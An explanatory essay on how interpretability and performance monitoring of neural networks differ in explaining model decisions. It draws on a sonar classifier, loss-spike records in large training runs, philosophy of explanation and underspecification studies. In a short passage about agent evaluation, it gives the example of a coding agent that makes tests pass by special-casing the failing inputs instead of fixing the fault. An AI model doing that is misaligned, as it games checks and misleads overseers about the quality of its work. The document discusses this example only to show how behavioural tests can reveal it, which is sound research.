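# Interpretability and performance monitoring of neural networks: what each can say about why a model decides as it does

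## Neural networks, performance records and the question of why

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters. An automatic procedure adjusts the parameters until the program does well on a collection of examples. Performance monitoring means recording measures of how well a network does, during training or in use, and reacting when they change. Interpretability is the study of what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does, though researchers dispute how much the word covers. This study is needed because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

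### How a network computes and learns

A small network from the 1980s has most of the basic parts. In 1988 Paul Gorman and Terry Sejnowski published a study of networks that classified sonar echoes as coming from either a metal cylinder, a stand-in for a mine, or a rock of roughly the same shape. The documentation of their data, *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks*, describes 208 echoes. Each echo is a list of sixty numbers that give the energy in different frequency bands. The network takes in these numbers and has two output units, one for "cylinder" and one for "rock". A layer of hidden units connects the inputs to the output units, with twelve hidden units in the version that did best on new echoes. A layer is a group of units that compute side by side from the same inputs. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a fixed range to produce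 its activation for that echo. The output units do the same arithmetic on the hidden units' activations. The weights are parameters, and the version with twelve hidden units has 744 of them.

Training lowers a number, the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. Write θ for all the parameters together, f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x, and y for the correct answer. The loss over N examples is an average of the errors ℓ on the single examples:

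L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The gradient ∇L gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Training moves all the parameters a small step the other way and repeats:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Gorman and Sejnowski started from random weights between −0.3 and 0.3 and went through the training echoes 300 times. This procedure does not specify what a hidden unit should respond to. Sanger, working at MIT at about the same time, listed this as one of three major problems with backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradient. He wrote that hidden units are often hard to analyse because gradient descent imposes no particular structure on the solution.

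Language models learn from text in the same way. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability p, the loss for that token is −log p, so a loss of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.41.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text, the residual stream, and every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write one layer as two additions, where h is the stream before the layer:

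h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for a set of attention heads. Each head weights the positions in the text by their relevance to the current one and adds the weighted mix of their information to the stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) stands for a block of hidden units, much like those in the sonar network, that processes each position separately. Because layers only add to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the starting numbers plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. Researchers can therefore ask how much a single head contributed.

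### What the measures mean

Accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier gets right. Engineers measure it on held-out data, which they keep out of training, because a network can fit its training examples without learning much that applies to others. With 24 hidden units, the sonar network got every training echo right and 89.2% of the held-out ones. With 12 units, it got 99.8% of the training echoes and 90.4% of the held-out ones right. *Sonar, Mines vs. Rocks* gives 82.7% for a simple rule that copies the label of the most similar known echo, and between 88% and 97% for three trained people.

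An accuracy of 90.4% on 104 test echoes means about ten mistakes, but it doesn't show how many were missed mines and how many were false alarms. The balance depends on how high the "cylinder" output must be before the operator acts. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all such thresholds. It equals the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen mine a higher score than a randomly chosen rock. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC and accuracy differ most when one class is rare. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

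Accuracy, AUROC and average loss are aggregate metrics, which summarize results on many examples in one number. A training curve plots such a metric against training time. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's parameters saved at one point in training. Engineers can resume training from it or test the network as it was at that point.

A held-out score predicts later performance only as long as the later data resemble the test data. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift, and Gorman and Sejnowski encountered a small one. They first divided their echoes at random, trained on 192 and tested on the other 16, and repeated this with different test sets until every echo had been tested. The twelve-unit network averaged 84.7%. A few of the divisions gave poor results, presumably because the test echoes came from angles that were scarce in the training set. They then split the echoes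 into training and test halves that both covered all the angles in proportion. Accuracy rose to 90.4%, even though the network trained on only 104 echoes. The angles of the echoes at sea will determine which figure better predicts the network's accuracy there.

### What engineers watch and what they decide

The simplest use of a training record is to decide when to stop training, usually when the held-out loss no longer falls. In large runs, engineers also use it to decide when to return to an earlier checkpoint. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives an unusually full account of this work for six language models, the largest with about 375 billion parameters. For an earlier model, *K2-V2* (2025), the team had monitored loss spikes (sudden jumps in the loss) and the overall sizes of the gradient and of the parameters. On the new flagship, a program checked the loss, normally about 0.9, every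 30 minutes. If the loss exceeded 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 in at least one of them, the program restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the trouble. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps for this purpose.

Engineers restarted the flagship run from a point earlier than its latest checkpoint forty times. In one episode, near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Restarting from step 199,500 did not help, since five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there again. Going back to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but further spikes followed, and the run restarted more than forty times from step 200,500 before a return to step 200,000 let it continue. The engineers did not know what caused the spikes. *K2-Horizon* only hypothesizes that they continued so late in training because the learning rate stayed at its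 peak. The size of the gradient gave almost no warning either. It was informative only in the last ten steps before a spike, when its rise may already have been part of the spike.

Other teams have responded differently to the same kind of record. According to *COPUS* (2026), the engineers who trained the language model PaLM 540B saw roughly 20 loss spikes. Each time, they went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch of data that had set off the spike. Those who trained OPT lowered the learning rate. In *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model of biological sequences and structures, the engineers did not intervene. They compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on held-out data and found essentially the same loss. In the chemistry model described in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), the loss did not recover by itself, and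 a run with an uncorrected spike would continue without ever converging. Its developers diagnosed the instability from the weight matrices and from trials with different designs, and saw no spikes in networks with fewer than ten layers. Harmless and harmful spikes can look alike when they occur, and these teams told them apart by waiting, by running a separate test or by examining the parameters.

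Monitoring continues after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring as any measurement of a system once it is at least partly in operation, and sorts it into six kinds, ranging from security to legal compliance. Functionality monitoring, the kind closest to the records of training, checks whether the system still works as intended. Once a system is in use, the correct answers often arrive late or never, so engineers also watch the inputs for drift, a gradual distribution shift. If the score falls or the inputs drift, they may retrain the network on newer data, move a threshold or withdraw the system. However, participants in the workshops behind the NIST report complained that it was unclear what to monitor and what to do once an anomaly had appeared.

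### Five questions about one classifier

Suppose that the sonar network labels a particular echo "cylinder". A user might ask:

- How often is the network right?
- When did it become right?
- Which parts of the input mattered?
- What information does the network hold inside?
- Which steps produced this output?

Performance monitoring can show how often a network is right and when in training it got that accurate. This network is right on about 90% of held-out echoes if their angles resemble those in training. Plotting test accuracy over the 300 passes through the data, or testing saved checkpoints, would show when it reached that level. Both results would be the same whichever echo we wanted to explain. Interpretability usually addresses the remaining questions, such as why the network decided as it did on a particular echo.

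The largest weights can be a misleading guide to which of the sixty frequency bands mattered. *Skeletonization*, a paper by Mozer and Smolensky from the late 1980s, demonstrates the problem with a small network trained on four inputs whose correlations with the correct answer were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The first input was enough to solve the task, but the learned weights followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01. Mozer and Smolensky then measured each input's relevance as the network's error without it minus the error with it. The first input scored 5.36 and the other three scored close to zero. This measure adds up errors over the whole training set, so it ranks inputs for the task in general. To find out which bands mattered for one echo, a user would need to measure the error on that echo alone.

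The question of what information the network holds concerns its activations. Nobody gave the sonar network the angle of an echo, but its twelve hidden activations may still contain it. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations, could test this. Even if the probe found the angle, the network might not use it.

Asking for the steps means asking which internal parts and operations turn this input into this output. All 744 weights are on file, so a patient person could redo the arithmetic for the echo by hand, but the complete list of multiplications would not show which features of an echo the network responds to. A more useful answer names a few parts and what each one does. Mozer and Smolensky could do this for a simple network with four on-off inputs, A to D, which had to switch its output on when A and B were both on, or when all four inputs were off. Of its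 two hidden units, one came to respond to the rule about A and B and the other to the exception. Over 100 repetitions, the rule unit had an average relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. Without the exception unit, the network would be right in 15 of the 16 possible cases. The resulting accuracy of 94% gives the size of the shortfall, but knowing what each unit does also lets a reader see that the network fails when all four inputs are off, because the missing unit handled that case.

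Even here, the result depended on the measure. When Mozer and Smolensky computed relevance from squared errors, the exception unit scored slightly higher, at 0.033 against 0.029. The network learns the exception last, so most of the remaining error comes from it, and squaring exaggerates its share.

### Two separate histories

Different groups of people developed interpretability and performance monitoring. Geoffrey Hinton showed in 1986 that networks can learn representations that spread a concept over many units, and in 1991 Jeffrey Elman traced a network's hidden states as it processed a sentence word by word. In the same period, Mozer and Smolensky wrote that opening up a network reveals only "a big pile of goo". Barez and colleagues follow this research through Zeiler and Fergus's 2014 pictures of the filters in image networks and a wave of work with probes between 2016 and 2019. In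 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed describing networks as circuits, sets of connected internal parts that together carry out a describable function, and others soon applied the idea to language models. Monitoring came from software engineering, and Rao and colleagues trace it to DevOps, a movement that by 2008 was building automated checks into the whole life of a program, and to MLOps, its later counterpart for machine learning. In 2026 they still listed the lack of direct visibility into a model's components and reasoning as a gap in monitoring.

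## What makes something an explanation of a model

Rao and colleagues found that monitoring lacks direct visibility into a model's components. Such visibility would not by itself produce explanations. Researchers who have tried to define what else is needed disagree about whether people must be able to understand an explanation, whether it must describe the inside of the network, and whether someone must have tested it by changing something.

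### Explanations for people

Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that most common metrics need only a model's predictions and the correct answers. He infers that people who have these metrics and still ask for an interpretation want something the metrics do not capture. One of his examples is a hiring program, which should serve productivity, ethics and the law, although engineers cannot easily write ethics or legality into a loss function. He adds that if trust meant only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model would deserve trust and interpretability would serve no purpose.

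Lipton found no agreed meaning of "interpretability" and sorted its uses into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can work through every step from the input and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. The small sonar network might pass this test, but a very deep decision tree or a linear formula with thousands of inputs would fail it. Lipton therefore rejected the common belief that some types of model are interpretable by nature. Looser senses of transparency require only that each part have an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure have known properties, such as always reaching the same solution.

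Post-hoc explanations give useful information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. They include captions, pictures and lists of similar past cases, and they can be plausible but wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second model describes the strategy in words. The second model learned from human players' explanations, so its sentences may not describe how the first model decides.

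Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to give people an explanation they can understand. They think some systems don't need it, such as a program that sorts letters by postal code, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because long use has shown that the system works. Interpretability is needed when people cannot fully state what they want from a system. They call this incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position, but nobody can list all the scenes in which a self-driving car might fail. They also separate global interpretability, which concerns the patterns a model uses in general, from local interpretability, which concerns the reasons for one decision, such as the rejection of a loan application.

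Their definition leads to experiments on people. In one design, a participant receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In another, the participant also sees the output and says what change would have led to a different one. These experiments measure what an explanation lets a person predict, but a participant could do well at both and still misunderstand how the model computes its output.

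Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, avoid this problem by separating explanation from understanding. In their view, every network, however large, is explainable, because making a valid explanation longer does not make it invalid. The complete list of multiplications for an echo would already explain the label. Interpretation means turning one explanation into another that people understand better. This fits the case of the person who patiently redoes the arithmetic by hand and understands no more than before. It also makes explanations very easy to get, since every computer program has one in this sense, and it leaves open how to check that the shorter version is still true of the network.

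Requiring human understanding may also be too narrow. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts people have no words for. A correct account of such a network might not meet Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition.

### What "mechanistic" adds

Many researchers now use the term "mechanistic interpretability" for explanations of the inside of a network, but they mean different things by it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to Chris Olah, who wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input to which the output is most sensitive. They found four current meanings, two technical and two cultural. The narrow technical sense covers research that discovers causal mechanisms leading from input to output through the activations in between, while the broad one covers any description of a model's activations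 or weights. In the cultural senses, some people use the term for the work of one research community, which grew out of Olah's project, and others use it for interpretability research as a whole. Neither cultural sense depends on the method used, so a paper may carry the label without any causal evidence.

Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate the narrow sense with a language model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Part of the mechanism is a set of induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier "A" and attend to the token that followed it. Some researchers require a complete causal path from input to output, so they would also want to know how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it gets from the attended token to its prediction. Few researchers have adopted this stricter definition, which excludes most of the early work in the field.

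Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation:

- **Model-level:** it concerns the network itself, leaving aside the software around it that chooses prompts, samples outputs or supplies tools.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, as opposed to convenient fictions.
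- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows a continuous chain of causes, step by step, without unexplained gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** it makes predictions that a test could refute.

The causal-mechanistic condition rules out several ordinary answers to a "why" question because they do not describe a step in the computation. One such answer is that the sonar network said "cylinder" because its purpose is to find mines. Another is that echoes with a lot of energy in a certain band usually get that label. The second is a statistical explanation, which needs only a condition X that changes the probability of the outcome Y, so that P(Y|X) ≠ P(Y). The model-level condition has a weaker basis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that it reflects how the field happened to develop, and that people usually deal with whole systems. This condition excludes accounts based on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning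 text that a language model writes before its answer.

They also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too, so that the values it predicts at each layer are close to the model's activations there. For example, a child who adds by counting on fingers and a child who adds column by column get the same sums, so a description of one child's method would be behaviourally faithful to the other child, but not explanatorily faithful.

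Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain this difference using three levels of analysis that David Marr described in 1982. The computational level covers what a system's task is and why its strategy suits the task. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level covers how these are physically carried out. The task of Mozer and Smolensky's network with four on-off inputs is to switch the output on when A and B are both on or when all four inputs are off. In its algorithm, one hidden unit handles the rule about A and B, and the other handles the case where all four inputs are off. Its implementation consists of particular weights, multiplications and hardware. Accuracy measures how often the network does its task, and the file of weights belongs to the implementation. Explanatory faithfulness concerns the algorithm, which neither of them shows directly.

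Barez and colleagues use a shorter test with two criteria. Mechanistic work must engage with a model's internals, such as activations, attention heads or learned parameters, and it must support causal claims by intervening on them. Methods that trace an output to particular training examples fail the test because they generally skip the computation in between. The survey is not entirely consistent, because a later definition requires only that researchers examine internal computations in relation to behaviour. That definition is close to the broad sense that Saphra and Wiegreffe describe.

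### What would have happened otherwise

The demand for interventions has a philosophical basis in the work of Woodward (1997). One of his examples is the strength of the electric field near a long charged wire. In standard notation it is

E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge per unit of length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant. With this formula a physicist can derive the field that is actually there. The physicist can also work out what the field would have been with twice the charge or at half the distance. For Woodward, the ability to answer such "what if things had been different" questions is what makes the derivation explanatory.

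An explanation has to concern the effects of interventions, which are changes to a supposed cause that can affect the outcome only through that cause. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one, because the storm does not depend on the reading.

In a neural network, let h be an activation and y the output for an input x. The claim that h helps to explain y implies something about what y would have been if h had taken a different value h′. Researchers can test this by running the network on x, replacing h with h′ once h has been computed, and letting the rest of the computation proceed. Nothing upstream of h has changed, so any difference in y must result from the change to h. Few other sciences allow such clean experiments. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, experimenters can intervene anywhere in a network to any precision and repeat the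 experiment exactly.

A record of scores does not support answers of this kind. It lists one number per checkpoint, M(θ₁), M(θ₂), and so on, each an average over many examples. The list does not include h, so it can't be used to work out what would follow from a different h. It does not show what the network would have answered if the echo had had less energy in one frequency band. It does not even show the network's actual answer to a particular echo, since accuracy stays the same if the network gets this echo wrong and another one right instead. In Woodward's example, the equivalent would be a daily log of the field strength that left out the charge and the distance.

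Scores can still be part of an explanation. Suppose engineers train the sonar network twice from the same starting weights and change only the learning rate. The difference in accuracy shows how accuracy depends on the learning rate, which causally explains the score. This explanation comes from comparing the two runs, so a single accuracy curve would not have provided it. The experiment also does not show which internal steps differ between the two networks.

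Erasmus and colleagues dispute Woodward's standard and defend older accounts of explanation, including one by Carl Hempel in which a statistical law explains an event by making it probable. Their example is a patient's breast cancer, which a mutation in the gene BRCA1 makes more likely. By Hempel's standard, a 90% success rate might help to explain why the sonar network got a certain echo right. It would not explain why the answer was "cylinder", because the same success rate applies to the rocks. Erasmus and colleagues agree that Woodward's approach can be useful, but they object to the idea that something is explainable only if its explanation is deep or satisfying. An engineer who wants to change a decision has a practical reason to prefer Woodward's kind of explanation, since it identifies something to change.

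The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* treats interventionist and mechanistic accounts as separate approaches, but research on neural networks can combine them. A mechanistic explanation of a network's behaviour names internal parts and steps, and researchers have tested such explanations by changing those parts and checking the result.

### Three objections to the division

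Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, denies that interpretability is fundamentally separate from other engineering tools. In *EIS II* (2023), he argues this with a parable based on a 2015 incident in which users found that a Google image service often labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, an expert called Alice studies the model at length. She identifies neurons and weights that seem to process faces and bodies, and supports her hypothesis with five types of evidence. Another researcher then edits the model as the hypothesis suggests, and it starts to label many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and notices that it contains few Black people. Retraining on more representative data mostly solves the problem.

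Casper concludes that interpretability tools are interchangeable with other ways of describing, evaluating and debugging a model. He treats an accuracy of 85%, a known bias in the data and a newly found circuit alike, as facts that may or may not help an engineer. He worries that researchers will otherwise hold clever methods to a lower standard than simple ones. A reader of the essay replied that when Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas, the company's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla.

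The parable shows that an account of internal parts can be detailed, well supported and wrong, but because it is invented, it cannot show how often Bob's method would beat Alice's. It also fits Woodward's standard fairly well. Bob's proposal led to a change in the data, and the error mostly disappeared, which is evidence that the error depended on the data. Alice's hypothesis failed when someone intervened on the parts it named. Casper therefore has a strong case against preferring evidence just because it is internal, but his story relies on interventions to separate the good diagnosis from the bad one. Bob still could not say which steps lead the retrained model to a particular label. Whether that matters depends on whether the aim was to repair the model or explain its decision.

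Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, accept the search for mechanisms but call the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches "at best, misleading". Philosophers of science define a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised to produce a phenomenon, so researchers must study behaviour to learn what needs explaining. Behaviour also helps them choose between candidate mechanisms, because different algorithms tend to fail on different inputs. If Mozer and Smolensky's network failed only when all four inputs were off, a researcher would have good reason to examine the unit that handles the exception. Researchers who alter an internal part also usually judge the effect by the output.

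Williams and colleagues have in mind carefully designed studies of edge cases and breakdowns, and warn against reducing the study of behaviour to measuring success at a task. Their argument therefore does not turn an accuracy score into an explanation. They also see no reason to expect a single correct way of dividing up a network, which is a greater challenge to the definitions above. Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules without insisting that only one of these levels contains the real mechanism. Sparse autoencoders, which separate activations into features, produce more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's choices. This may only mean that different divisions suit different purposes, though many researchers regard it as a defect.

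Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to hold the opposite view, that a trained network contains an ideal explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. Yet they accept that the right level of precision depends on the user's goals. Someone who wants a safety guarantee needs more detail than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. The remaining disagreement is whether only one account of the network is true. It does not affect the need for testing, because a way of dividing the network that suits some purpose must still correctly predict what happens when someone changes a part.

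Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, take a third view. They are concerned with agents, systems that carry out a series of actions in an environment, and they think that experiments on behaviour can reveal much of what scores conceal. They express the problem in terms of identification. Let π be an agent's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, let M(π) be its score, and let φ(π) be a property of interest, such as its strategy. The score does not identify the property if there are two policies with

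M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B)

Two coding agents may both make a program pass all its tests, one by writing special code for the failing cases and the other by repairing the general fault. A behavioural test adds a second measure, B(π), which is computed from the agent's actions and must differ whenever φ differs. For the coding agents, B(π) might use the size and structure of their edits.

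Some behavioural tests are also interventions. Cherep and colleagues describe a system that intercepts web pages on their way to a shopping agent and changes the prices, ratings or persuasive messages, so that experimenters can attribute a change in what the agent buys to what they altered. In their experiments, the agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to every kind of signal tested. This is causal evidence about why an agent chooses a product, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations. Like any external test, though, it misses strategies that appear only in situations nobody has tried. Cherep and colleagues see such work as complementing mechanistic research, much as Marr's levels complement one another. Behavioural tests can identify a pattern, and internal studies can then investigate how the network produces it.

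### Borderline cases

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any piece of evidence. Does it come from inside the network? Is it about one decision or an average over many? Does it identify a mechanism? Has anyone tested it by an intervention? Two measures that engineers take from inside a network show why a yes to the first question is not enough.

A gradient-norm plot follows the overall size of the gradient during training:

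‖∇L‖ = √( Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ)² )

For the sonar network, this formula reduces 744 slopes to one number per step. A jump in that number means the loss has become more sensitive to the parameters as a whole, but it does not show which parameters are responsible or what they do. On the K2 team's flagship run, the gradient norm gave only a few steps' warning of a spike, and even a perfect warning would not have identified the cause.

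Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed a quality score that requires no training or test data. It starts from a layer's weight matrix W, with N rows, and the eigenvalues λ of the matrix WᵀW/N. These numbers measure how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions. In many well-trained networks, a few eigenvalues are very large, and the upper end of their distribution roughly follows a power law:

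ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

Here ρ(λ) is the density of eigenvalues of size λ. A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail, which has more very large eigenvalues. The score combines the exponents of the different layers, and among related models, those with lower scores tend to have higher test accuracy. Someone choosing between downloaded models can compute the score without running any of them. Martin and Mahoney link heavy tails to correlations that the weights acquire in training, so their theory may help to explain, through a general law about networks, why some networks do better on new data. The score is the same for every echo the network receives, so it cannot explain why the network labelled one echo "cylinder".

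The table applies the four questions to these two measures and five other kinds of evidence. The answers describe typical uses.

| Evidence | Does it use the inside? | One decision or an average? | Does it name a mechanism? | Tested by intervention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy dashboard | No | Average over examples | No | No |
| Gradient-norm plot | Yes, all parameters together | Average over a batch of examples | No | No |
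| Weight-spectrum quality score | Yes, the weight matrices | Neither; one score for the whole model | No | No; compared with accuracy across models |
| Saliency map | Uses gradients through the network, but reports only on the input | One decision | No | Not usually; calculates the effect of tiny input changes |
| Probe alarm | Yes, activations | One decision at a time | No; names a property it detects | No, unless someone also alters the activations |
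| Altered shopping page | No | Usually an average over many trials | No | Yes, on the input |
| Ablated circuit | Yes, selected parts | Either | Yes | Yes, on the internal parts |

Saliency maps are hard to classify because a gradient does provide limited "what if" information, namely how a very slight change to each pixel would affect the output. Lipton warns that this information may hold only for that exact image, since moving a single pixel can produce a very different map. A case in Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024) shows another limitation. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can mistake an apple for a phone if someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on it, an error that ordinary reliability tests had not predicted. Highlighting the label as important does not explain why the word influences the output more than the fruit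 does. Researchers found a better explanation by studying CLIP's internals, where they discovered neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This also let them predict how written labels would affect CLIP's output for other images.

### Why looking inside is not enough

The gradient norm and the weight-spectrum score would both count as "mechanistic" in the broad technical sense, since both describe a model's internals. But they are also aggregate metrics, and can leave a particular decision as unexplained as accuracy does.

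A more specific reading can also mislead, since a probe may find an echo's angle in activations even if the network doesn't use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, which a successful probe can show. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes the network do worse at tasks that depend on it. It must also be possible to make the network misrepresent the property. If researchers copy in the activations for a different angle, the network should behave as though the echo had come from that angle. Testing the last two criteria requires changing the activations, so a probe alone is not enough.

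Ablation means removing part of a network or replacing its activation with a neutral value. It provides causal evidence, but that evidence can still fail to identify a mechanism. If the sonar network stops answering "cylinder" when a certain hidden unit is removed, the answer depended on that unit in some way. The unit might detect a property of metal cylinders, or it might merely keep the output above the threshold for every echo. Barez and colleagues likewise write that changing a behaviour by an intervention supports a much weaker claim than identifying its mechanism precisely. To support the stronger claim, researchers need to predict the effects of several different changes, including changes that should have no effect.

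Even careful studies can disagree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, discuss two research teams that analysed networks trained on the same algorithmic task. Each team produced what appeared to be a valid mechanistic explanation, but the proposed mechanisms were incompatible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest judging such rivals partly by how well they predict observations that were not available when the researchers devised them. They also prefer explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small modification would improve the balance between accuracy and simplicity. If E is an explanation, Acc(E) the probability it gives to the observed data and k(E) its complexity, then E should be at a local maximum of

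hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Adding an exception to an explanation after every failed prediction may make it fit the old data better, but each exception increases k(E). Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare testing an explanation on new observations to testing a machine learning model on held-out data. A mechanistic explanation can overfit the cases that inspired it, just as a network can overfit its training examples.

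## Models with equal scores and different reasons

Two models can have the same accuracy score but reach their answers in different ways, because the score measures only how often a model is right. Suppose a test set has 1,000 photos of cows and camels. In 950 photos the animal stands on its usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels, and in the other 50 the backgrounds are swapped. One model identifies the animal by its shape and makes 50 mistakes scattered over the whole set, so its accuracy is 95%. A second model uses only the background and also scores 95%, because it gets the 950 usual photos right and the 50 swapped ones wrong.

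An experimenter now cuts out every animal and pastes it onto the opposite background. If the pasting itself does no damage, the shape model still scores about 95%. The background model drops to 5% because it gets only the 50 unusual photos right. If the shape model made mistakes at the same rate on both groups of photos, the two models already disagreed on about 95 photos before the swap. Each was right on about half of those, so their scores were equal.

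With two possible answers per photo, the number of ways to get exactly 50 out of 1,000 wrong is

1000! / (50! × 950!) ≈ 10⁸⁵

All these sets of answers have the same accuracy. Many different functions agree with each set, because it doesn't determine how the model would label any other photo. A network can also compute the same function in many ways. For example, the formulas 2(a + b) and 2a + 2b always give the same number by different steps, and researchers have found networks that use different algorithms for the same arithmetic task.

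### Training runs that differ only by chance

The photo models are invented, but ordinary training can produce similar cases. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer language model. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a particular task, here judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentence pairs came from a collection called MNLI. All the copies started with the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the starting weights of a small final classifier and the order of the training examples. Both depend on the random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator.

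On 9,815 new pairs from the same collection, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Their individual answers were also similar, with two copies agreeing on 93.1% of the labels on average. All 100 copies were right on the same 6,526 pairs and wrong on the same 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test designed to expose shortcuts. In the training data, a sentence made up of words from another sentence usually follows from it. A model that relies on this will wrongly conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On such pairs, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with a mean of 19%, where guessing would give 50%. All the copies did badly on some other constructions. For example, when the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", no copy got more than 4% of the pairs right. The shortcut therefore seems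 to have affected every copy, but the seed influenced how strongly it did so on particular constructions.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that fit the training data about equally well, and that which one a run reaches depends on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful copies as using syntax, and the others as treating a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. It also cites Juneja and colleagues' finding that the two groups lie in separate basins of the loss. Two models share a basin if gradually changing the parameters of one into those of the other does not raise the loss much. Separate basins suggest that the groups differ substantially, but they do not show the steps either group uses to process a sentence.

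Some score differences between seeds mean very little. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but an estimated 0.21 points if the supply of similar test examples were unlimited, so most of the variation came from the particular test set. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when a language model's fine-tuning was repeated with only the seed changed, scores varied about twice as much as the usual sampling error, which was ±3.4 points for the 1,000-question benchmark. The researchers had previously treated smaller differences as effects of their training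 methods. The range from 0% to 66% among the BERT copies is much too wide to dismiss as sampling error.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem a general description. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Let F be the set of functions a network could learn, R(f) the expected loss of a function f on such data, and ε a small tolerance. The nearly best functions then form the set

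F* = { f in F : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε }

where R_min is the lowest loss that any function in F achieves. A held-out score can show that a model belongs to F*, but it does not show which member of F* the model is. This causes trouble when the members behave differently on other data.

A standard model of epidemics, which D'Amour and colleagues use as a warm-up, shows how this happens. Let I be the number of infected people, S the number who can still catch the disease, N the population, β the transmission rate and D the average number of days for which a person is infectious. Then

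dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

Early on, nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 per day for β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also for β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs fit early case counts equally well. But with the first pair, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second, about 4.5%. A program that fits β and D to the early counts may return either pair, depending on its starting values.

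D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the training data favour a flawed model. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The marks carried information that was missing from the rest of the image, so the most accurate model for those data had to use them. In such cases, repeated training runs should produce models with the same fault. With underspecification, a sound model would score as well as a flawed one, but the training procedure does not favour it.

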